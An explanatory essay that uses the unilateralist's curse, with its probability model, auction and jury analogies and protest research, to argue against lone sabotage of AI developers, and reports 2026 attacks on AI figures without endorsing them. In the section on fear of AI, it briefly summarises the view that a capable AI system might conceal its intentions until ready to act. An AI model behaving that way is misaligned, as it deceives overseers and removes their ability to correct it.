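# The unilateralist's curse as an argument against lone sabotage of AI development

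## What is the unilateralist's curse, and why is it raised against lone attacks on AI companies?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful action too often when any one member can decide to take it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and illustrate it with an imaginary case. Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost one degree.

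The nineteen refusals to release aerosols did not affect the temperature, because no government could refuse on behalf of another. The whole world got the climate that the most enthusiastic government wanted. This did no harm if the cooling was a good idea, but if it was a bad one, a single misjudgment among twenty governments was enough to bring it about. With forty capable nations, a misjudgment would have been even more likely.

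Bostrom and colleagues assume that every party wants what is best for everyone and that they disagree only about what that is. In their model, each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the group still errs towards acting. Other nations can make up for one that underestimates the value of the cooling and holds back, but they can't make up for one that overestimates it and acts. The effect matters even in quite small groups. If four people can each carry out an act whose harm is as large as the typical error in their estimates, there is about an even chance that at least one of them will do it.

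The twentieth nation may still have been right. The curse concerns how often such decisions go badly when everyone follows their own estimate, and sometimes the one that disagrees has seen something the others missed.

### The basic terms

In another of the paper's imaginary cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people build defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the work at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

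The *initiative* is the action being considered, here the disclosure. Its *true value*, V*, is how much good or harm it would actually do, which each scientist can only estimate beforehand. The *optimist* is the person with the highest estimate, here the scientist who spoke at the conference. He also behaved as a *naive agent*, someone who acts whenever their own estimate is above zero, without taking into account that colleagues with the same evidence had estimates below zero. The scientists were in a *unilateralist situation*, in which each member of a group can bring about or block an outcome whatever the others want.

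The word "block" covers cases where an outcome needs everyone's cooperation, such as a treaty that takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it. The person with the lowest estimate of its value then decides, and good initiatives fail too often. This is called *spoiling*, and Bostrom and colleagues treat it as the same curse in reverse.

Their remedy is the *principle of conformity*: people in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. One way to do this is to follow a *deference norm*, a rule under which a person lets a law, a vote or a group's judgment decide whether they act. Any such rule needs a *reference group*, the people whose judgments count when someone asks whether others agree. For the virus, this might be the laboratory, all virologists, or everyone who could catch the disease, and the choice can change the answer.

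Bostrom and colleagues took their real and imagined cases from fields such as virology, nuclear secrecy, journalism and gene editing, and did not include attacks on AI companies. Applying the argument to such attacks depends on who fears AI and what those people have concluded about violence.

### Fear of AI, and what most people who feel it think of violence

Some researchers and campaigners believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. One of the best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years for an international ban on building machines much more intelligent than people. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) sets out the reasoning for a general reader. Engineers build a modern AI system by writing a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want, and nobody fully understands what the numbers do. Yudkowsky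 expects that keeping control of something far more intelligent than its makers would take a lot of trial and error, as most new engineering does. But a sufficiently capable system might hide its intentions until it was ready to act, and people would then have no chance to learn from their first serious error. He points to a public statement in which several hundred signatories, including academic computer scientists and Nobel laureates, called AI an extinction risk to take as seriously as nuclear war.

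Many people inside and outside the field think this outcome is unlikely. The curse applies however dangerous AI turns out to be, because it concerns how people choose under uncertainty.

Yudkowsky opposes attacks on AI companies, though his beliefs might lead a newcomer to expect otherwise. His main reason is that attacks would not work. He argues that competitors would buy the chips of any company that closed, and that if one researcher stopped, somebody else would make the next discovery a few months later. He thinks only a worldwide rule could stop the technology, and that an attack would not bring one closer. He adds that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often than violent ones, because a faction that turns to violence loses the sympathy of the public and politicians.

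Others expect violence to actively harm the cause. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several ways it could backfire. Executives who fear for their lives might hurry to deploy their systems instead of pausing. Laboratories might cite security as a reason to classify research and cancel outside audits. Payment processors and venues might refuse to deal with peaceful safety organisations, which would then struggle to operate. Nobody has tested these predictions, but they are plausible enough to raise serious doubt about whether V* is positive or negative.

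Very few people seem to openly defend the argument that fear of extinction justifies attacks. In another discussion on the same forum, *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, one participant says they have only heard people attribute the argument to someone else, never make it sincerely. That is one person's experience, and people who hold the view have good reason to keep quiet about it.

A few people do appear to have drawn the violent conclusion. Attacks and threats against AI companies and their supporters rose in 2026, or at least became more visible. In April a man threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. By early May, according to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), the most extreme online rhetoric had turned into the targeting of individuals. In September Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI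 Lab*, reported vandalism at a laboratory, and Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, described threats against local officials.

There are no exact figures on anti-technology attacks. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, notes that nobody has yet compiled a comprehensive database of them and that existing databases file many incidents under other headings. He attributes the recent wave mainly to lone actors and small decentralised cells, with little coordination between them. Their motives vary. The anarchist groups in his survey object to surveillance, war and damage to nature, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home*, lists lost jobs and the strain on local electricity and water among the wider public's complaints. The suspect in the Altman case had allegedly predicted on a personal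 blog that AI would cause extinction. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that the courts have yet to rule on the allegations in that case and in a shooting in Indianapolis four days earlier, and that two incidents do not establish a unified movement.

### What counts as lone sabotage

*Lone sabotage* here means unlawful damage, disruption or violence against AI developers that one person decides on without anyone's authority.

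Lawful protest is the plainest of them, and it can be effective. In April 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts, a town of 12,000 near St. Louis voted out every incumbent on its council after the council approved a data center. Peaceful civil disobedience breaks the law, but openly and usually to persuade people. In both cases the outcome depends on other people's judgment. A protester who has misjudged the issue will mostly fail to convince anyone, and the error goes no further. A saboteur can act on a mistaken estimate without convincing anyone, so no one else's judgment prevents the harm.

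Whistleblowing is a harder case because an employee who leaks a document acts alone, often against the wishes of every colleague with access to it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse applies to leaks. But a leaker releases information, and other people then decide what to do about it, whereas an attack that causes physical damage or injury doesn't give them that choice.

Yudkowsky wants states to be ready to use force against AI projects. He proposes a treaty that would place the specialised chips used for large AI systems under international supervision, with an airstrike on a rogue data center as the last resort if diplomacy failed. Opponents have presented this as a call for people to bomb data centers. He replies that lawful force comes from a short list of known sources whose rules people can learn, so they can predict and avoid it, which the victims of a private attack cannot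 do. This distinction puts state action outside the definition of lone sabotage, but states are still subject to the curse, as the twentieth nation was in the geoengineering case.

Small cells are a borderline case. An agent in the model can be a whole country, so a cell that decides in secret and acts as one body counts as a single agent, and much of the argument applies to it. An individual is still the clearest case, because an individual may have heard no second opinion.

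People can reject lone sabotage and still oppose AI, and this distinction has some practical importance. Lubrano warns that treating peaceful critics of technology as extremists would confirm what extremists say about surveillance and oppression, and so help them recruit.

### Hopeful about the act, pessimistic about AI

"Optimist" is an awkward word here for whoever puts the highest value on the initiative. When the initiative is sabotage, that person usually has a very dark view of AI and is optimistic only about what their own act would achieve.

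How dangerous AI is and how much good an attack would do are separate questions. Yudkowsky thinks that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but also that violence against its developers is useless. He argues that shutting down five percent of AI research would make everyone die slightly later, not save five percent of humanity. He compares the would-be attacker to a parent who wonders how sure they must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies. Their certainty is irrelevant because killing puppies does not cure cancer.

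Pessimism about AI makes it easier to overrate an attack. Someone convinced that AI will kill all eight billion people alive might guess that an attack would lower the chance of that by one in a million. By that guess, the attack would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which can seem to outweigh any harm to its victims. But if it instead raised the chance by one in a million, say because frightened companies sped up, it would cause 8,000 more deaths in expectation. Nobody can measure a change that small or even tell its direction. So among the people who fear AI most, estimates of the lives saved will vary very widely, on both sides of zero, and the more they vary, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the truth.

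HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* describes the same danger from a security perspective. It says that "almost any act can seem justified" to a person who sincerely believes that a technology will end the species, but that such violence remains uncommon because few people hold the belief intensely enough to kill for it.

The objections that Yudkowsky and others raise concern what an attack would do, and a determined person can always suppose that their case is the exception. One commenter on the LessWrong thread *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo* comes closer to the curse, arguing that guardrails exist for a reason and that people are generally not smart enough to foresee what will happen when they break them. That argument applies to everyone's judgment. The curse adds a reason to doubt the person who wants to go ahead in particular,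 because their estimate of the attack's value was the highest among everyone who considered it. They have this reason for doubt even if they can find no flaw in their own reasoning.

Many people who fear AI are capable of attacking an AI company, and nearly all of them judge that they should not. Anyone who concludes otherwise therefore has reason to doubt their own judgment before everyone else's.

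## Why does the person who most overrates an act decide whether it happens?

When one willing person is enough to carry out an act, it goes ahead if the group's highest estimate of its value is above zero, whatever the other estimates are. How often a harmful act goes ahead depends on how many people judge it, how harmful it is and how large their errors tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues combine these three factors in a short formula.

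### From one person's error to a group's

Suppose that N people can each carry out the initiative. None of them knows its true value, V*. Each estimates the value as V* plus an error, d, so someone with an error of +2 thinks the initiative is two units better than it is. All the errors come from the same probability distribution, and one person's error doesn't help predict anyone else's. The distribution's cumulative function, F(x), is the chance that an error is no larger than x.

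Now suppose the initiative is harmful, with V* = −1. A naive agent goes ahead if −1 + d is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1. In general the error has to be greater than −V* (a positive number, since V* is negative), and the chance of that is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

Each person holds back with probability 1 − p. The harm stays away only if all N of them hold back, and because the errors are independent, the chance of that is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one person acts is therefore

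P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Every extra person makes it less likely that everybody holds back. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that P rises towards certainty as N grows. The one exception is that nobody acts if errors have a maximum size and the act is so harmful that even the largest error could not make it look good.

To apply the formula, Bostrom and colleagues model people's errors with a normal distribution (a bell curve) that has a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of errors are then smaller than 1 in either direction, and only about one in twenty is larger than 2. An act with V* = −2 does harm equal to twice the standard deviation. The table gives the chance that at least one person carries out a harmful act.

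| True value (V*) | 1 person | 5 people | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Smallest group in which someone will probably act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 5 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 21% | 90% | almost 100% | 31 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 13% | 74% | 514 |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | about 21,900 |

The people in this model are good judges. When V* is −1, each of them correctly refuses 84 percent of the time, but a group of four has a 49.9 percent chance of producing the act, and adding a fifth person makes the act more likely than not. When V* is −2, each person is right nearly 98 percent of the time, but a group of a hundred still produces the act nine times out of ten. Larger groups have more chances for somebody to make a large mistake, even though no individual's judgment gets worse.

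The bottom row is more reassuring. If V* = −4, probably none of a thousand people would carry out the act, and it becomes more likely than not only with about 21,900 people. So if large errors are rare, it takes far more potential actors to make a very harmful act likely than a mildly harmful one.

Large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve, but nobody knows whether judgments about sabotage follow one. A Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation produces extreme errors more often. Under that distribution, about 400 people would be enough to make the act with V* = −4 more likely than not. With a thousand people, the probability would be 83 percent, compared with 3 percent under the bell curve.

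The spread of opinion matters just as much. If everyone's errors were twice as large, an act with V* = −4 would be as likely to happen as one with V* = −2 is now, and the number of people needed for an even chance that someone acts would fall from about 21,900 to 31. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, expects the curse to be stronger for this reason when people judge small chances of catastrophe. People have little data on such risks, so their conclusions depend on which theory they favour and differ widely. Guesses about how an attack would change the risk of extinction are an example.

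Group size also changes which acts do the most damage on average. An act's average loss is its harm multiplied by the probability that someone does it. In a group of five, the average loss is 0.58 for an act with V* = −1 and only 0.02 for one with V* = −3. In a group of a thousand, it is 1 for the milder act and 2.2 for the worse one. A small group mostly has to worry about mildly bad acts, because someone will probably try those and almost nobody will try the terrible ones. In a large group, someone will probably try the terrible ones too.

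### Why the highest estimate is too high

Even when five people judge an act without bias, their highest estimate falls below its true value only if all five underestimate it. The chance of that is one in 32, and for ten people it is one in 1,024.

The size of the overestimate also grows with the group. If errors are normally distributed, the higher of two estimates is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the truth. The highest estimate averages about 1.2 standard deviations above it for five people, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. Adding people can raise the highest estimate but never lower it, because a newcomer's estimate replaces it only by exceeding it. The rise slows as the group grows, which is why the lower rows of the table require such large groups.

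Economists call the same effect in auctions the *winner's curse*. According to Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988), three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first described it in 1971. When several companies bid for the right to drill on land that would be worth the same to any of them, each relies on its own experts, and the company with the most hopeful experts tends to win. Even if the experts' estimates are right on average, the winner's estimate is probably too high. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. That gap shows how much competent companies could disagree about the value of the same land, though it doesn't prove that the winners overpaid.

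Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested the effect on 419 business students. They held 48 sealed-bid auctions of coins and paper clips, with each lot worth $8, and told the students how many people they were bidding against. The students' average guess of a lot's value was $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the average winning bid was still $10.01.

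The winning bid was below $8 in 22 of the 48 auctions, and a handful of extremely high bids greatly raised the overall figure. The curse works through such bids, because the highest bid sets the price in an auction, even if a few absurd guesses would hardly affect the average of a large class.

Bazerman and Samuelson also found that winning bids rose with the number of bidders and with the students' uncertainty about the value. Uncertainty seemed to matter more. By their rough estimate, 20 percent more uncertainty raised the average winning bid by 43 percent, while 20 percent more bidders raised it by 5 percent. The students did not bid noticeably lower when they faced more competitors, although they had more reason to.

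Evidence from real auctions is less clear. Thaler describes two analyses of the same oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico. One found that the companies lost money on average. The other, which made different assumptions about prices and interest rates, found that they made a profit, but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have made more by bidding less. Companies have a strong incentive to learn from overbidding because they lose their own money. But in a unilateralist situation, the person acting wants to benefit everyone, and everyone shares the harm if that person's estimate is wrong.

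### The same people, voting

A large group can be very accurate if no single member's estimate decides the outcome. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at an English livestock show, where around 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014) gives the middle guess as 1,207 pounds and the true weight as 1,198. The typical individual did far worse, according to *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026). Galton pointed out that a majority of the competitors would reject any guess other than the middle one as too high or too low. In a unilateralist situation, the outcome depends on the highest guess, which everyone else would consider too high.

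The classic mathematical result about group accuracy is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its premises. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, greater than one half, independently of the others. Under these premises, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

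Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, which they describe in terms of average estimates, though strictly it concerns majority votes. Suppose each member of a group has an independent 16 percent chance of wrongly favouring an act whose true value, V*, is −1. If any one of them can act, the highest estimate decides, and the chance of a mistake is 40 percent for a group of three and 58 percent for a group of five. If the same people decide by majority, the chance is about 7 percent for three and 3 percent for five.

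One weakness of the theorem is that voters often share evidence and assumptions, so they tend to be wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it untenable to suppose that a huge electorate would be infallible. But even if adding voters improves a decision only modestly, that is the opposite of the curse, in which adding people who can act alone makes a mistaken act more likely.

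### Good initiatives, lasting harm and vetoes

A group is less likely than one person to miss a good initiative. Someone judging alone wrongly refuses an act with V* = +1 as often as they wrongly carry out one with V* = −1, which is 16 percent of the time. A group of five misses the good act only if all five refuse, which happens about once in ten thousand cases, but it carries out the harmful act 58 percent of the time.

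A note to the 2013 version gives the average result for a group of naive agents as V* × (1 − F(−V*)^N). With five people, the result is almost exactly +1 for the good initiative and −0.58 for the bad one. The group gets nearly all the benefit of the good initiative, but also more than half of the avoidable harm from the bad one.

So the person who acts on a good initiative has usually overrated it too, but the overestimate does no harm. Thaler similarly distinguishes between an auction winner who loses money and one who makes a smaller profit than expected.

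Whether any one person should be allowed to act depends on which initiatives people are likely to consider. Three decades before the curse had a name, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied a version of this question in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. They compared an organisation in which either of two reviewers can approve a project with one in which both must. If each reviewer approves a given project with probability p, the chance of acceptance is p(2 − p) in the first organisation and p² in the second.

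Suppose each reviewer approves 84 percent of good projects and 16 percent of bad ones, the same error rates as before. If one approval is enough, the organisation accepts 97 percent of good projects and 29 percent of bad ones. If both reviewers must approve, it accepts 71 percent of good projects and under 3 percent of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that the second approval is worth requiring if projects that divide the reviewers do more harm than good on average. This is more likely when bad projects are common, or when a bad project's harm is much larger than a good project's benefit.

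Irreversible acts make the problem worse. If others can undo an act, the most optimistic person decides only what happens first. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even then people waste effort reversing mistakes, may notice the damage too late, or may end up in a long struggle where one side keeps repeating the act and the other keeps undoing it. If nobody can undo the act, a single error is permanent. Their example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits into Australia in 1859 and reportedly expected them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

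Refusals are easy to reverse. Someone who decides against an act today can change their mind next month, so the same group gets repeated chances to make the mistake of acting. To the extent that people's errors change over time, five people who consider an act twice are like ten who consider it once. The harm from an attack on a company is only partly reversible, because the company can replace its equipment but nobody can bring back a person who has been killed.

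Spoiling, in which an initiative needs everyone's agreement, turns all of this around. Let q = F(−V*) be the chance that one person wrongly judges a good initiative to be harmful. The chance that at least one person blocks it is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

This is the earlier formula with q in place of p. If errors are symmetric, the table also applies once the minus signs in its left-hand column are changed to plus signs. At least one of five people then blocks an initiative with V* = +1 in 58 percent of cases, while a harmful initiative with V* = −1 gets past all five in only about one in ten thousand.

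Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes serve national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would do the most good. When the United States vetoed a resolution on Israeli settlements in 2011, for instance, it argued that the resolution would get in the way of peace talks. One government could likewise block a treaty to halt AI development if the treaty needed every government's consent. Even if a veto blocked a good treaty, a lone attack would be no less likely to be a mistake.

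### What the result assumes

The formula is correct, but it describes an idealised group. The figures in the table depend on the following assumptions, some more than others.

- People's errors are independent. If they all rely on the same mistaken forecast, they may all be wrong together, and a large group may contain far fewer separate judgments than it has members.

- Errors are as often too low as too high. The curse can survive without this. Bostrom and colleagues note in the 2013 version that if people tend to be too hopeful, even one person may be likely to act, though this is a separate problem from the curse. If people tend to be too cautious, the curse might happen to cancel out their caution in some cases, but a growing group will still eventually contain someone who acts, as long as large enough errors remain possible.

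- Everyone is aiming at the common good. V* therefore includes the harm to an attack's victims as well as any benefit to others. Selfish or vengeful people can do harm for other reasons. The assumption is there to show that good intentions are not enough to prevent it.

- One person is enough. Nobody else can stop the act, and nobody else's help is necessary. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because the drug still has to get through many stages of testing designed to catch such dangers. A mistaken estimate at the start does little damage if other people's judgments come later.

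- The value of the act does not depend on who carries it out. An unusually skilled or well-informed person therefore gets no better result than anyone else. The model also counts only whether the act happens at least once. In a group of a thousand, about 23 people would on average favour an act with V* = −2, and the model treats this as one harmful outcome. If each of them carried out a separate attack, the harm could be many times greater.

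- Everyone acts naively. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* accepts the formal result but argues that people often leave out this condition when they discuss it. A careful person would notice that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' restraint may be evidence against the act. They would then want a higher estimate before going ahead, and the percentages in the table would no longer apply to them.

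## Does someone weighing sabotage fit the model?

Someone considering an attack on an AI company could accept all of this mathematics and still deny that it applies to them. Listing the argument's premises shows which they would have to reject.

1. Many people could commit an act of lone sabotage, and each of them decides separately.
2. One of them is enough. If anyone goes ahead, the consequences follow whatever the others wanted.
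3. They all want what is best for everyone, and each goes ahead if their own estimate of the act's value is above zero.
4. Their estimates contain large errors, and one person's error is at least partly independent of another's.
5. The act would do more harm than good, so V* is negative.

Together these premises imply that the group will commit too much sabotage. That is a claim about a pattern, and a person could agree with it while believing that their own plan is one of the good ones. The argument therefore has a separate conclusion for that person, which is that they should lower their own estimate. This conclusion doesn't require V* to be negative, since nobody who is still deciding knows whether it is. It requires a different premise:

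6. Most of the other people who could act have considered it, with similar evidence and similar aims, and have decided against it.

Whether a group will carry out too many harmful acts is a separate question from whether one member should lower their estimate of an act's value. Suppose a thousand people will each consider a harmful act over the coming years. The group will probably produce too much of it, but the first person to consider it has no refusals to learn from. Or suppose that an act would do good and most people wrongly reject it. The group then doesn't carry out too many harmful acts, but the one person in favour still has reason to lower their estimate, because their situation looks to them just like one in which the majority is right. Their lowered estimate may still be above zero.

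### Numbers, motives and errors

Bostrom and colleagues usually discuss groups whose members could be counted, such as laboratories, governments or news outlets, but nobody can count the people able to attack an AI company. This hardly matters for a mildly harmful act, because five people are enough to make it likely. For an act with V* = −3, under the same bell curve, it would take more than five hundred people, and it's unclear whether that many have ever seriously weighed such an act.

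The model assumes good motives, which leaves out a good part of the real danger. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the commentator Zvi wrote that the most alarming response to the attack on Sam Altman's home was in the comments on an Instagram post, where members of the general public cheered the attack for reasons that had nothing to do with extinction. The curse applies to people who sincerely believe they are acting for humanity, and has little relevance to someone acting from a grudge.

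Even that person probably wouldn't act as soon as their estimate passed zero. Most people need a much stronger reason before they will hurt anyone, and this offers a lot of protection. If V* is −1 and everyone requires an estimate of at least +2, only an error greater than 3 leads to action, and it takes more than five hundred people instead of five to make the act likely. But the protection is weakest for the people this argument is about, because someone who believes that eight billion lives are at stake can produce an estimate above almost any fixed threshold.

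Someone weighing sabotage could easily be badly wrong about whether it would help. Careful researchers have reached conflicting results about whether violence helps a cause (see the studies of violent protest below), so well-meaning amateurs could honestly reach either conclusion. It is harder to judge how independent their errors are, because many people who fear AI have read the same few writers.

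### The argument over blockading OpenAI

People began raising the curse in discussions like this some years before the 2026 attacks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Alistair's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, Alistair asked why nobody was taking direct action to bring about the pause.

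Alistair listed possible forms of such action, mostly drawn from the British climate movement. They ranged from pickets and peaceful mass protest, through strikes, roadblocks and office occupations, to vandalism and sabotage. The theory behind such action came from Martin Luther King: activists create a crisis that people cannot ignore, the public starts to discuss the issue, and eventually a government imposes a moratorium. Alistair thought this approach was neglected and potentially very effective, partly because AI companies were fewer than fossil fuel companies and seemed less powerful.

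Another user replied that this was potentially a unilateralist's curse and that people should be careful. Alistair took this to mean that one well-behaved country might pause while worse ones carried on. The user instead meant a case in which many LessWrong readers consider blockading OpenAI's offices with signs and shouting. Most of them conclude that it could do serious damage by making OpenAI's engineers hostile to safety work, polarising the issue, and leaving the public thinking about killer robots from films. A small minority disagrees and holds the blockade anyway. The user advised that minority to coordinate with a larger group, think harder and listen to other people's arguments.

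Alistair asked whether the curse also applied to protests against fossil fuel companies. The user thought it applied less and gave three reasons. Experts broadly agree that more carbon dioxide is bad, but not that AI will cause extinction. There have already been many climate protests, so another one is unlikely to shape how people see the issue. And a clumsy climate policy still tends to cut emissions somewhat, while a clumsy AI policy might achieve nothing. Alistair answered that the case for a moratorium doesn't depend on extinction, since AI could cause other catastrophes, and cited a 2021 survey in which 44 AI risk researchers gave a median estimate of 32.5 percent for existential risk. Alistair also took the point about clumsy policies as a reason to want competent ones.

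Both of them spent much of the exchange on how dangerous the problem is, which is separate from whether a tactic works. Climate scientists' agreement about carbon dioxide doesn't cover whether roadblocks work, and a survey median of 32.5 percent doesn't measure whether blockades do. The point about earlier protests is much more relevant to the curse. When people have tried a tactic many times, its effects are roughly known, so estimates of its value should lie closer together. In 2023 nobody had blockaded an AI company on any scale, so estimates could differ widely.

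The environmental magazine Grist reports that researchers at the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication reviewed 50 recent studies and found that climate protests tended to move media coverage and public opinion towards their cause. Even disruptive protests did not appear to backfire. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a study with more mixed results: extreme protests risked turning people against the groups responsible but might raise concern about climate change in general. This evidence supports Alistair's side of the dispute on roadblocks and soup on paintings, but it doesn't cover the tactics at the far end of the list.

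### Does the argument rule out ordinary protest too?

A blockade is much milder than sabotage, and the same reasoning could apply even to a lone protester with a placard. Alistair was surprised at how unpopular a proposal to picket OpenAI had been on LessWrong. If the curse means people should stay at home whenever most of their peers doubt a tactic, the argument would prove too much, because it would have stopped many first protests, including some that began movements.

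Part of the answer is that a picketer still has to convince other people, so one person cannot produce the important effects alone, good or bad. The exception is a very early protest that sets how the public sees an issue, as Alistair's critic feared.

The law also treats protest and sabotage differently, which matters for the curse. A society that protects peaceful protest has collectively decided to let individuals protest on their own judgment and to tolerate their mistakes. Someone who commits sabotage overrides the society's decision to prohibit it.

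The size of the harm matters too. If five people can each take an action whose harm equals the typical error in their estimates, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of them will. If both the harm and the typical error are a hundred times larger, the chance stays the same but the average loss is a hundred times greater. Guesses about extinction fit this pattern because the stakes and the uncertainty grow together. Wide agreement is a modest thing to ask for before an act that could kill someone, though it would be excessive for handing out leaflets, where the worst likely outcome is some wasted time.

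Irreversibility adds to this difference. If a group pickets an office and the public turns against it, the group can stop the next day, and the result helps narrow other people's disagreement about the tactic. A reversible tactic can therefore be worth trying even if most people doubt it. Anything people learn from a killing comes too late to help the victim, and the movement may not recover its reputation.

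Evidence about results also favours protest. *Do Protests Work?*, a critical review of the research, reports 90 percent confidence that protests work in certain contexts. Its best evidence comes from studies that compare places where it happened to rain on the day of a protest with places where it did not. Bad weather often shrinks or cancels protests, so this comparison comes close to assigning protests at random. Unexpected rain on the day of the conservative Tea Party protests in 2009 reduced the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections by about one percentage point. These were large protests about familiar issues, and the results may not carry over to a handful of people outside an AI laboratory, but they suggest that V* for peaceful protest is often positive, in which case the curse does no damage.

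### Is V* negative for sabotage?

The curse cannot settle the same question for sabotage, because the model takes the value of V* as given. If an attack did more good than harm, the model would count in favour of having more people able to carry it out, since they would be less likely to all wrongly hold back.

If five naive agents face a long series of initiatives, some with V* = +1 and the rest with V* = −1, they will carry out nearly all the good ones and 58 percent of the bad ones. They will therefore do better than a group that never acts if more than about 37 percent of the initiatives are good. In a group of a hundred, somebody carries out nearly every initiative of either kind, so the agents' careful judgments have almost no influence, and the group gains on average only if more than half of the initiatives are good. Showing that lone sabotage does harm therefore requires evidence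 about what attacks achieve.

Yudkowsky's April 2026 essay gives the most direct argument that such attacks achieve nothing. He argues that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all of the company's AI research, its researchers would go to work elsewhere, and he thinks AI would stay on the same course. An attacker could hardly do more to a company than its leaders could by closing it.

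He contrasts this with causes in which partial success helps. Someone who stops one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air and makes the world very slightly cooler. But if superhuman AI anywhere would kill people everywhere, stopping one laboratory protects nobody. He argues that it also barely delays superhuman AI, because research doesn't slow down in proportion to the number of researchers who stop.

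Even a short delay might have some value, however. A commenter on nablatheta's *Terrorism is bad actually*, an essay arguing that AI safety campaigners are right to reject violence, didn't endorse violence but asked whether someone who had given up on international cooperation might still value another month or two of normal life for their family. In the model, such a delay could make V* positive if nothing outweighed it. But Yudkowsky's point about replacement makes it doubtful that an attack would produce the delay, which removes most of the benefit an attacker might hope for. Any remaining benefit would have to exceed both the harm to the victims and any damage to the prospects of a lasting solution. Whether V* falls below zero therefore depends on the size of these harms, and the largest beyond the direct harm to victims is likely to be political.

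Yudkowsky cites taunts as evidence about that political damage. Some supporters of rapid AI development taunt people who fear extinction for not being violent, and he infers that the taunters expect violence to help their own side. Zvi collects several of these taunts, including one that told an activist to bomb a data center if she really meant what she said. But he reads them as a trap in which anyone who supports violence can be condemned as a monster and anyone who refuses can be dismissed as insincere. That trap would work whatever the taunters believed about an attack's effects, so the taunts are weak evidence about V*.

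### What the studies of violent protest found

Yudkowsky claims that nonviolent movements succeed more often, but he gives no figures. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, and six times as often where regimes cracked down.

These figures have serious limits as evidence about sabotage. Movements choose their tactics, and one that can draw huge crowds has a reason to stay peaceful and a better chance of winning. Some of the difference in success may therefore come from popularity rather than nonviolence. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute their result mainly to peaceful campaigns attracting more people. A lone attacker has no campaign, violent or nonviolent, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could accomplish.

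Experiments avoid the problem that movements choose their own tactics. Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021), in *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support*, combined 16 studies with 4,598 participants. Typically, people read about a real or invented movement that used either violent or nonviolent methods, then said how willing they were to support it. Support for nonviolent movements was higher by an average of a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). With an effect of that size, a typical person who read about the nonviolent movement would be more supportive than about 60 percent of those who read about the violent one.

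This compares nonviolence with violence, so it could mean that peaceful methods attract people, that violent ones repel them, or both. Orazani and colleagues note that most of the studies had no control group, which is needed to separate these effects. In the studies that had one, nonviolence raised people's willingness to help by 0.17 standard deviations, though this fell just short of statistical significance (p = .090). Violence made almost no difference (d = −0.03).

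This matters a good deal for V* because the model compares an act with doing nothing. These experiments suggest that a violent movement forgoes support it might have won peacefully, but they don't show that violence leaves it with less support than doing nothing would. Since almost everyone who could commit sabotage could also campaign, the forgone support is still a real loss, but this is a weaker finding than the claim that violence backfires.

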